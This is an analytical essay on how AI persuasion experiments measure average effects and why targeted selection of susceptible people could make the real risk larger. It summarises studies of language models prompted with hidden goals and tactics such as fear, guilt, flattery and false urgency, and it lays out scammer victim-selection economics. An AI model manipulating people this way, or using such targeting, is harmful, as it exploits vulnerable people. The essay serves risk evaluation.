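# Why AI persuasion tests must account for which people are targeted

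## What do AI persuasion tests measure, and on whom?

An AI persuasion test is an experiment that measures how much talking to a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, changes what people believe or do. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that one team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had studied nearly 100,000 people by December 2025. In most tests, researchers recruit participants, randomly choose which of them will talk to the persuasive model, and report the average change.

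Fraudsters look for the few people who will pay and drop the rest, and a model used for fraud could do the same. A model's average persuasive effect on recruited volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the people such a model would target.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is the kind of persuasion that works by bypassing a person's ability to reason. A roofing salesman who points to slipped tiles and explains what rain will do to the rafters is persuading without manipulating, because the householder can check the argument and weigh it. If he invents a storm warning, he is manipulating. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction in health advice, between a model that gives a person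 facts that lead to a sound decision and one that frightens the person into a bad decision.

Suppose a salesman visits a hundred households and eight sign up for roof repairs. The compliance rate, the share of approached people who do what the persuader asks, is 8%. But some of the eight would have repaired their roofs anyway. The average effect accounts for this because it is the mean difference in outcome between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. If three in a hundred households order repairs on a similar street that the salesman never visited, the average effect of his visit is five percentage points.

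Susceptibility is the probability that a particular person does what a particular persuader asks in a particular situation. A homeowner's susceptibility may be quite different with another roofing salesman, or a week after her ceiling leaks, so it is safer not to treat it as a fixed trait unless someone has shown that it is one. Target selection is choosing which people to approach or keep pursuing, as when a salesman skips houses with new roofs and knocks only where an elderly owner lives alone. Tailoring is adapting the pitch to the person once the conversation has begun. Researchers have tested tailoring by AI several times, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings as conflicting.

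### A standard test, step by step

Gausen lists four ways to study a model's influence that are cheaper than experiments on people: checking whether the model refuses to manipulate, letting it talk to a simulated user, hiring experts to provoke it, and reading the logs of real conversations. The first two are the most common. Her team still regards randomised trials on human participants as the best evidence about outcomes, because a transcript contains the argument but not its effect, which depends on who is reading and what that person already thought.

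In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such trials, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data.

The team recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and paid them about £12 an hour. In the first three trials, which concerned political attitudes, participants could return for several sessions on different issues.

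Software randomly assigned each participant on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was a human or a machine. The persuader argued about one of ten positions on UK policy for between two and ten turns, and the participant could leave after the second. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

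Participants rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again afterwards, and the team averaged the three. It then compared the final ratings of the persuasion groups with those of the control group, adjusting for each person's starting attitude and for the issue. The control matters because people's answers can drift when they answer the same question twice, and without a comparison that drift would look like persuasion. In the first two trials the AI's average effect was 13.9 points on the 100-point scale. (A figure like that is compatible with nearly everyone moving a little or with some people moving a lot.)

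The human opponents were much more skilled than the untrained strangers usually used for comparison. Besides laypeople, the team recruited the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise live, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Some debaters used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments, but the gap only narrowed to 4.1 points.

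The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters when it was limited to messages of about 55 words and delayed by about 92 seconds. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost at once. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

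When 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In the fourth trial, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. The trial compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The share of people who donated was six percentage points higher in the AI group than in the canvasser group, and donors in the AI group gave about 13 pence more each. When participants were given another £1 about four and a half months later, neither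 group showed a detectable effect.

A pound that a researcher has just handed over is easy to part with, and the team describes the stakes as low, but the trial is still more informative about behaviour than most of the literature. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders and extracted twelve effect estimates. Ten concerned attitudes, one concerned intentions, and only one measured behaviour, as a compliance rate in a quiz. This matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

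### Testing for manipulation

The AI persuaders in those trials were told to supply information. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when a model is told to manipulate. They ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each person dealt with one of three domains: public policy, where the model argued for or against a proposal; finance, where it promoted one of two invented investment funds; or health, where it promoted one of two invented dietary supplements.

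About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions naming specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the same goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive. The rest, the control group, read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again on a 0–100 scale, then chose whether to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The petitions, charities and funds were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

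Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people who had started on the opposite side from the openly manipulative model switched to its side and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The shares who switched were 65% and 35%, so the odds ratio does not mean that 3.44 times as large a share switched. The table below gives shares, calculated from the study's counts, because they are easier to read.

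| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated part of bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: spent bonus on supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Of the three choices about money, only the investment decision showed a statistically clear effect. The control group read cards that were themselves persuasive, so these figures measure what a chat adds to one-sided reading, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion against a conversation about something unrelated. The cards also seem to have worked unusually well in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from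 focus groups, which may partly explain the model's weak effect there.

The study measures efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy, shown in the table above, is whether the influence works. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate. To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the goal. The automated judge was accurate on clear cases but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on borderline ones, so the gap between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

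One version of the model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other but was little more successful. On policy topics, the two versions did about equally well, and conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to end in a change of belief. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people. It is also doubtful that simulated people can stand in for real ones, because the rates of manipulative replies rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when the researchers replaced the participants with a language model.

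Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. King, writing for the company, adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

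### Who takes part

All of these experiments use random assignment, which is easy to mistake for random sampling. If a researcher splits a thousand volunteers into two groups by coin toss, the groups will differ only by chance, so the researcher can attribute a later difference between them to the conversation. But random assignment doesn't make the volunteers resemble the rest of the population. For that, the researcher would have to draw the thousand people at random from the population and get them to take part.

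*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats internal validity (whether a study correctly measures an effect in the people it tested) and external validity (whether the result holds for other people and settings) as separate requirements. It lists heavy reliance on convenience samples, which consist of whoever is easy to recruit, as a threat to external validity. It recommends that researchers state the population, task and AI system to which they expect a finding to apply.

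AI persuasion studies usually rely on convenience samples. All seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled drew their participants from online panels, five of them from Prolific. Researchers then narrow the panel further. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), whose first experiment randomised 8,412 people, admitted UK adults fluent in English and removed anyone who failed a bot check or an attention test. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used a stricter filter, requiring at least ten earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of 85% or more, so other researchers had already accepted most of each participant's work. Of the 469 people who began, 274 remained in the analysis, and about twelve of those were 65 or older. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used an even narrower sample of 53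 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with a mean age of about 23.

These filters are useful because bots and people who click without reading add noise, and a trial with many of them would underestimate persuasion. But the filters all favour people who are at ease online, follow instructions and finish what they start. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the measured effect. Experienced panel members may have grown wary of researchers' tricks, or they may be unusually compliant because their pay depends on following instructions. They also read to the end because they are paid to, which can make persuasion look stronger than it would be outside the study.

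Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an automated engagement check, and a further 3.5% to 5.0% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner. In two of the four trials the dropout rate differed between conditions, although the AI's lead held under pessimistic assumptions about who had left. The lead also held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. That is reassuring about differences among people who sign up for online studies, but the team acknowledges that people who would never sign up may respond differently.

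### Whom the ethics rules keep out

Researchers deliberately exclude another group for ethical reasons. The clearest case is an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants faced either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful option was a fitness tracker that was cheap to buy but came with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

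Participants rated the four options, talked with one of three agents for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden objective and a scoring scheme that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and nothing for the good one. The third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

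In the financial scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of decisions after talking to the helpful agent, 61.4% with the manipulative agent, and 59.6% with the manipulative agent that also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Adding the tactics did not measurably increase these rates, much as explicit instructions to manipulate added little in the DeepMind study's policy experiments. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. The decisions were hypothetical, so no money was at stake, and the options had no brand names or reputations to guide participants.

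Sabour and colleagues required participants to be over 18, able to use a computer, experienced with AI assistants, and free of current physical or mental illness. They excluded people who were already unwell because deceiving them could add to their distress. Of 326 people who registered, 252 completed the study, and the researchers disqualified 19 of those for not following the guidelines. The average participant was about 31 years old.

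Few ethics committees would want that rule relaxed, and Akbulut and colleagues also hold that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment. But the rule leaves a gap in the evidence about people whom a dishonest persuader has no reason to spare. Someone with severe depression or early dementia might be easier to manipulate than the average participant, or might be harder to engage, and a sample without such people cannot show which. Among the participants who remained, lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in the financial scenarios. This is weak evidence about susceptibility, because the team examined more than twenty characteristics and would expect about one association of that strength by chance.

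### Who chooses the target

In all of these trials, the researchers' software decided who talked to whom. The expert humans who faced the AI could choose their issue and prepare for it, but they had to take whichever participant the platform sent them. Sabour and colleagues gave their agents each participant's personality scores, which the agents could use to tailor their messages but not to decide whom to approach. None of the designs gave persuaders a list of names or let them swap an unpromising participant for a better one.

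AI persuasion tests measure average effects because they use random assignment. If a roofing salesman chooses which houses to visit, comparing the households he visited with those he skipped mixes the effect of his pitch with his skill at spotting likely customers. Random assignment removes that choice, so the comparison estimates the pitch's average effect on the recruited group. This is the right quantity for a persuader who talks to everyone. For one who first searches for susceptible people, the relevant quantity is the effect on the people the search finds, which depends on how much susceptibility varies between people and how well the persuader can detect it. Akbulut and colleagues name highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable populations as a subject for future work.

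## When does an average result hide the risk?

A hypothetical caller claims to be from a bank and asks people to read out the security code on their phone. In population A, everyone has a 2% chance of complying. In population B, 4% of people have a 50% chance and the rest never comply. The average compliance rate is 2% in both. These figures and the variations on them below are illustrations, not estimates of how susceptible real people are.

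A researcher who calls 1,000 randomly chosen people once each should expect about 20 to comply in either population. The actual count will usually fall between 11 and 29, with the same chance variation in A and B. Nobody reads out a code to a caller who hasn't asked for it, so the compliance rate equals the average effect. The researcher would report an effect of two percentage points in both populations, although in B only about 40 people in every thousand are at risk.

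### What a selective caller gains

Lift is the compliance rate among selected people divided by the rate among randomly chosen people. In A, even a caller who knows everything about everyone gets a compliance rate of 2%, so the lift is 1 and selecting people doesn't help. In B, the same caller phones only the susceptible 4%, half of whom comply, so the lift is 50% divided by 2%, or 25.

Real selection is never perfect. Suppose the caller in B screens people first, perhaps by seeing who answers a text message, and flags 48% of the susceptible people and 3% of the others. In a town of 10,000 people, 400 of whom are susceptible, the screen flags 192 susceptible people and 288 others, so 40% of the flagged people are susceptible. Half of the 192 comply. Those 96 people are 20% of everyone flagged, so the lift is 10. Calling 480 people at random would produce about ten codes.

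This screen misses more than half of the susceptible people, and most of the people it flags would never comply. It still works because it discards 97% of the people who aren't susceptible. If it let through 10% of that group instead of 3%, it would flag 1,152 people, only 8% of them would comply, and the lift would fall to about 4. Whether a lift of 4 or 10 is worthwhile depends on the cost of pursuing people who never comply, which is the central question in the economics of advance-fee fraud.

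### What a second attempt reveals

A researcher who calls each person once cannot tell A from B, because a randomly chosen person complies 2% of the time in both. Calling more people would only measure the 2% more precisely. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves a general version of this. If p is a person's susceptibility, then t independent attempts per person give information only about the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power. One attempt gives the average of p. Two attempts also give the average of p², which, for a given average of p, is larger when susceptibility is more unequal.

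They illustrate the idea with a large collection of coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land one of each, nearly all the coins must be fair. If half the coins had heads on both sides and the other half had tails on both sides, half of all flips would still come up heads, but every coin would land the same way both times.

Now suppose the researcher calls the same 1,000 people again. The expected results are:

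| Outcome after two calls | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Complied both times | 0.4 people | 10 people |
| Complied once | 39.2 people | 20 people |
| Never complied | 960.4 people | 970 people |

Each round on its own still produces about 20 successes in both populations, so the researcher has to keep track of individuals and not just totals. Someone with susceptibility p complies twice with probability p². Averaged over the population, which mathematicians write as E[p²], this gives the share of people who comply both times. Dividing it by E[p], the share who comply the first time, gives the chance that a person who complied once will comply again:

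E[p²] / E[p]

In A this is 0.0004 divided by 0.02, or 2%. In B it is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or 50%.

*The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk* (Valberg, Stensrud and Aalen, 2018) derives the same formula for illness that runs in families, with a relative's illness in place of the first attempt. It also shows that the repeat rate is (1 + CV²) times the average rate, where CV is the standard deviation of the risk divided by its mean. That multiple is 1 in A and 25 in B.

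A modest ratio can hide large differences in risk between people. In one model of family risk, if 1% of the population is at high risk, that group must have 12.2 times everyone else's risk for one affected relative to double a person's risk. By the same arithmetic, if people who complied once were only twice as likely as average to comply again, a small group could still be twelve times as susceptible as everyone else.

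Even two attempts per person may not show how concentrated the risk is. Suppose that out of every 3,000 people, 20 always comply, 160 comply a quarter of the time and the rest never do. Two rounds of calls would produce the same expected results as in B, but a caller who could find the 20 people who always comply would achieve a lift of 50. A third call would distinguish the two cases, because 75% of the people who had complied twice would be expected to comply again, compared with 50% in B.

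### When the first attempt changes the person

The repeat formula assumes that the first attempt does not change the person. A real first attempt might make someone wary or persuade them that the caller is genuine.

Suppose everyone starts with a 2% chance of complying, as in A, but complying raises a person's chance to 50% and refusing lowers it to about 1%. Two rounds of calls would produce the same expected results as in B. But selecting targets before the first call wouldn't help, because everyone would be equally susceptible. Selection would help only afterwards, when the caller could go back to the people who had complied.

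Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events*, which used Swiss and Australian surveys that followed people for two decades. They considered three explanations for why misfortunes such as illness and job loss accumulate for some people: bad luck with equal risk for all, lasting differences in risk, and a self-reinforcing process in which each misfortune raises the risk of the next. The self-reinforcing process fit the number of misfortunes people accumulated much better than equal risk did. But differences between people and households predicted misfortunes better than earlier misfortunes did, so lasting differences and self-reinforcement may both contribute.

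A large study of phishing, in which fraudulent emails lure people into clicking a link, gives some idea of how much the assumption matters for deception. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails overall, but on 20.04% when they had clicked on the previous email and 9.25% when they had not.

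Anyone who clicked saw a training page meant to make them more careful. The team estimates that clicking and seeing the page instead raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. It concludes that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. The lower estimate supports that conclusion, but at the upper estimate, the earlier click would account for more than half of the 11-point gap.

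The effect was also larger when the emails were more similar. In the model that produced the upper estimate, an earlier click added 4.1 points when the two emails shared no persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. A researcher who repeats a nearly identical pitch may therefore overestimate how much people differ.

### Three conditions for target selection to matter

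For targeting to matter, susceptibility has to vary between people. An average effect does not show whether it does, and can even hide effects in opposite directions. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 52% of people given the cards invested their bonus, compared with 62% of those given the manipulative model. The model may have drawn in 10% of people and put nobody off, but the totals would be the same if it had drawn in 48% and put off 38%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that even experimental data cannot identify the share of people whom a treatment harms, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Researchers can sometimes put bounds on that share.

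The persuader also has to be able to tell who is more susceptible. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) separates differences that people's recorded characteristics explain from differences that they do not. A subgroup effect, the average effect among people who share measured characteristics, captures only the explained part. If B's susceptible people were spread evenly across ages and incomes, every age and income group would show the same two-point effect, and knowing someone's age and income would not help a caller choose whom to target. The caller might still learn something useful from a person's reply to an opening message, which the researcher had not recorded. Equal subgroup effects therefore rule out targeting by the characteristics that define the subgroups, but not by other information. How well persuaders can predict susceptibility in practice has to be measured.

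Finally, the persuader has to be able to reach the goal through a few people. Weiss and Roberts (2025) describe how criminals bribed overseas customer support agents for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to hand over confidential records. The criminals obtained data on tens of thousands of customers, and the theft could cost the company $400 million. Coinbase blamed a "small group of insiders" (Fortune, 2025). The case shows that a very damaging crime can require few accomplices, but it is not evidence about AI persuasion because the attackers were human and paid for help.

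### One accomplice or a whole electorate

If each of n people complies independently with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is (1−p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

Suppose the caller in population B needs only one accomplice and approaches each person once.

| Whom the caller approaches | Compliance rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 approaches | Approaches needed for a 99% chance |
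|---|---|---|---|
| Random people | 2% | 18% | 228 |
| People flagged by the imperfect screen | 20% | 89% | 21 |
| Only susceptible people | 50% | 99.9% | 7 |

A caller who can make hundreds of approaches without being caught will probably find an accomplice even in A, where selection is useless, so a low average is not very reassuring. Selection matters most when the caller can make only a few approaches, for example because an employee who refuses may alert the security team.

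Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from "weakest-link" systems, whose reliability depends on the person who makes the least effort. In his model, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. An office where any employee can copy the customer database resembles a weakest-link system, and each new employee with access is another person an AI might persuade to copy it.

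An election is usually closer to the total-effort case. Suppose a candidate trails by 30,000 votes among a million voters, so 15,000 people must switch sides, and suppose the compliance rates in A and B are the chances of switching. A persuader who talks to everyone once wins about 20,000 switches in either population, which is enough. A persuader who uses the imperfect screen in B talks to 48,000 people and wins 9,600 switches, so the candidate still loses even though each conversation is ten times as productive.

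For a persuader trying to move a whole electorate, the average effect multiplied by the number of people reached is a sensible measure of risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports averages of this kind. But an average can hide the risk in a very close election. If the candidate trails by only 300 votes, 150 switches would close the gap, and the screen cuts the number of conversations needed from about 7,500 to 750.

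### When people's resistance is linked

The formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that people respond independently, but in an office a single warning can make everyone refuse. Suppose a firm has 50 employees who each have a 2% chance of complying, and a caller tries each of them once on the same day. If their responses are independent, the caller has a 64% chance of finding an accomplice. Suppose instead that on half of all days a recent warning makes everyone refuse, and on the other days each employee has a 4% chance of complying. The average is still 2%, but the caller's chance of success falls to 44%. Even if the firm had thousands of employees, that chance could not rise above 50%.

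A person who resists once may also keep resisting. Ten independent calls to a randomly chosen person in A have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. In B the chance cannot exceed 4%, because 96% of people will refuse every time. When people have stable but unequal susceptibilities, repeated attempts on a random person succeed less often than the formula predicts from the average, although the variation helps a persuader who can choose targets.

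Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern when language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all the problems rose much more slowly towards 100%, because the models had almost no chance of solving a few of them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem on each attempt. After ten attempts, it will have failed to solve about 0.1% of them. If its chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the problems, the average is still 50%, but about 9% will remain unsolved.

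People also differ more in their responses to phishing than the simple formula implies. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,733 employees of one company who received up to eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. They found that 32.10% of employees clicked at least once, and 30.62% of those who clicked did so on two or more emails. If every employee had been equally susceptible and had received all eight emails, the 32.10% figure would imply a 4.7% chance of clicking on each one, and only about 16% of those who clicked would have done so more than once.

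Some of the excess repeat clicks came from the experiment. Some employees received emails with a warning, which greatly reduced clicking, and employees assigned to see a training page after falling for an email clicked more often than those who were not. The repeat clicks therefore do not show how much of the variation came from differences between the employees, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from the average. If every employee had a 4.7% chance of clicking on each email, 91% would click at least once in fifty emails. That forecast is too high if many employees would almost never click.

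## Why do advance-fee scammers send messages most people would ignore?

In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays to collect a fortune that does not exist. A typical email comes from a supposed lawyer who needs a foreign partner to help move millions of dollars abroad and offers a generous share. If the victim agrees, the scammer soon asks for a tax payment before the money can move, then a processing charge, and so on until the victim gives up or runs out of money. *The gift of the gab* (2019) notes that these fees are the purpose of the scheme, and that the name "419 scam" comes from an article of the Nigerian Criminal Code. *Trend and Emerging Types of 419 Scams* (2023) found that business proposals were the type reported most often, but other emails announced a lottery win or compensation for an earlier scam.

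Advance-fee scam emails are notorious, and the senders make little effort to disguise them. For *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley examined a website that catalogues these emails. He found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. By then, Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Scammers invent the rest of the story, so they could just as easily claim to live somewhere less suspicious, such as Portugal.

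Herley argues that scammers have a reason to put off people who would reply but never pay, even if this also loses them some paying victims. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to answer the replies, often many times and sometimes by telephone. That work is wasted on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying.

### Whom is it profitable to pursue?

Herley's model has N people, of whom M are viable targets. Pursuing a viable target earns the scammer a net profit of G, while pursuing anyone else loses him C in wasted effort. The density of viable targets, d, is M divided by N.

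Someone who believes the letter but has no money, or whose bank blocks the transfer, is susceptible but not viable. The model also divides people into two fixed groups, whereas susceptibility is a probability.

If the scammer pursues everyone, he gains G from a fraction d of the population and loses C on each of the others. He makes a profit only if:

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, a scammer profits only if a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. If failures cost nothing, sending can be profitable however few people are viable, so senders of ordinary spam have little reason to be selective.

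A selective scammer can make two mistakes. He can pursue someone who never pays, which is a false positive, or he can skip someone who would have paid. Herley calls the share of viable targets he pursues the true positive rate, tp, and the share of non-viable people he pursues the false positive rate, fp. The expected return is:

(d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N

The two rates rise and fall together. Suppose the scammer scores everyone by how promising they look and works down the list from the top. As he continues, he reaches more of the viable targets but also wastes effort on more people who will never pay. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of viable targets he has reached, on the vertical axis, against the share of non-viable people he has pursued, on the horizontal axis. It runs from the bottom left, where he pursues nobody,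 to the top right, where he pursues everybody. The curve is a straight diagonal if his scores are worthless. If they are informative, it rises steeply at first, because the highest-scoring people are the most likely to be viable, and then flattens.

The scammer should stop where the next person on the list is no longer worth the effort. Herley shows that the slope of the curve at this point is:

((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

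The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. A person is worth pursuing if their odds of being viable are better than C to G. Before the scammer looks at anyone's score, the odds are d to 1 − d. A person's score multiplies those odds by the slope of the curve at the point corresponding to that score. If 1 person in 100 is viable and a success earns nine times what a failure costs, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the scammer needs 1 to 9. He should therefore pursue only people whose scores multiply the odds by at least 11.

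### What happens when victims become rarer

In Herley's main example, the scammer's scores rank a randomly chosen viable target above a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the viable group has the higher mean. (The paper prints the difference between the means as 1.18, apparently a misprint for 1.81. A difference of 1.18 would give the right ranking only about 80% of the time, while 1.81 reproduces Herley's results.)

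The table applies his rates to 100,000 people, with G equal to nine times C. The profits are calculated from those rates and rounded.

| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the best stopping point | 1 | 11 |
| Share of viable targets pursued | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of non-viable people pursued | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Viable targets pursued | 8,180 | 340 |
| Non-viable people pursued | 16,380 | 1,290 |
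| Profit from the best strategy | 57,200 × C | 1,800 × C |
| Profit from pursuing everyone | 0 | −90,000 × C |

The scammer judges people equally well in both columns, and each success is worth the same. But when viable targets become ten times rarer, he finds 1/24 as many victims and earns about 1/32 as much. He has to be stricter because the pool now contains many more people who will waste his time. If he kept his old cutoff, he would reach 818 viable targets instead of 340, but he would pursue about 18,000 other people and lose money.

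The decline is steeper at lower densities. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 200 million are viable and that a success earns 100 times what a failure costs. The best stopping point is then where the slope is about 1,000, and the same scammer pursues only 0.19% of viable targets there, or about four people. (Herley gives 80 at one point, but that matches his curve for a scammer who ranks people correctly 95% of the time.) A scammer who ranked them correctly 99% of the time would pursue 32.1% of viable targets, or about 640 people. When victims are rare, most of the harm depends on how well the scammer can recognise them.

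Herley estimates that a scammer might need hundreds of examples of viable targets to learn to identify them with 99% accuracy, but when viable targets are rare he has few examples to learn from. He therefore has to find many victims before his judgement is accurate enough to find them profitably. Criminals also compete with one another, so they have little reason to share what they learn.

Bad luck makes learning harder still. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. The scammer has a 37% chance of finding no victim in his first 1,000 attempts and losing $20,000. He couldn't tell whether he had been unlucky or the scheme was hopeless. Herley argues that a scammer with a limited budget will therefore be more cautious than he would be if he followed the formula, even when the potential reward is very large.

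Most people could be vulnerable to some scam even if each scam works on very few of them. Herley imagines 10,000 scams, each of which would work on a different 0.01% of the population. Everyone would fall for one of them, but with the 90% ranking and a success worth 20 times the cost of a failure, the most profitable strategy would reach fewer than 1% of people. Testing any single scam would also make almost everyone look immune.

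### How a bad letter selects good targets

The sender of a bulk email knows almost nothing about its recipients, so he can't score them in advance, but his choice of wording affects who replies. Herley suggests that a ridiculous story puts off people who have seen it before, would look it up, or would ask a sensible relative. Those who still reply are more likely to go on to pay. Recipients therefore sort themselves by whether they reply, which is called self-selection.

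Suppose a scammer can send one of two letters to a million people, 100 of whom are viable. Each viable target who replies brings a net profit of $2,000, and each of the other replies wastes $20 of labour. The response rates here are invented:

| | Plausible letter | Far-fetched letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from viable targets | 80 | 40 |
| Replies from other people | 10,000 | 500 |
| Gain from viable targets | $160,000 | $80,000 |
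| Labour wasted on other people | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | −$40,000 | $70,000 |

The far-fetched letter finds half as many victims as the plausible one, but it is the only one worth sending at current labour costs. If labour cost less than about $8 per reply, the plausible letter would earn more. AI could make labour far cheaper than that. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had language models play both sides of a delivery-fee scam for about 2.5 cents per simulated payment.

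An average could also badly mislead a researcher in this example. If the scammer corresponded with randomly chosen people, 0.01% of them would pay. Of the people who reply to the far-fetched letter, about 7.4% pay, a lift of roughly 740. An experiment that randomly assigned 1,000 people to correspond with the scammer would have a 90% chance of recording no payments.

Economists call this kind of sorting a separating equilibrium, because different types of people reveal themselves by behaving differently. Marginal Revolution's *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012) applied the term to Herley's argument. An article in SecurityWeek describes how researchers used the same method to catch fraudsters, by advertising goods such as a camera at excessive prices. Honest buyers ignored the advertisements, but fraudsters replied because they never intended to pay.

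### Strategy or imitation?

Herley shows that a far-fetched letter could be profitable for the scammer. Whether scammers write such letters for that reason is a separate question, and Radu Umbres, an anthropologist, has raised several objections in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*

The most serious problem with Herley's explanation is that he counted the letters scammers send without knowing which ones earn money. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian letters and hardly ever succeed, while a few skilled fraudsters make most of the money with more believable stories. The Nigerian letter would then be, in Umbres's phrase, "the weapon of the weak scammer". Herley's source, a website that catalogues scam emails, may make the problem worse because it will miss letters so convincing that nobody recognises them as scams.

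Umbres also suggests that scammers copy one another, since newcomers would have little money to try anything else. If the first successful letters came from Nigerians, their friends and relatives would have imitated them, and the format would have spread through families and ethnic networks that cross West African borders. That would explain why so many of the other letters in Herley's sample mention neighbouring countries.

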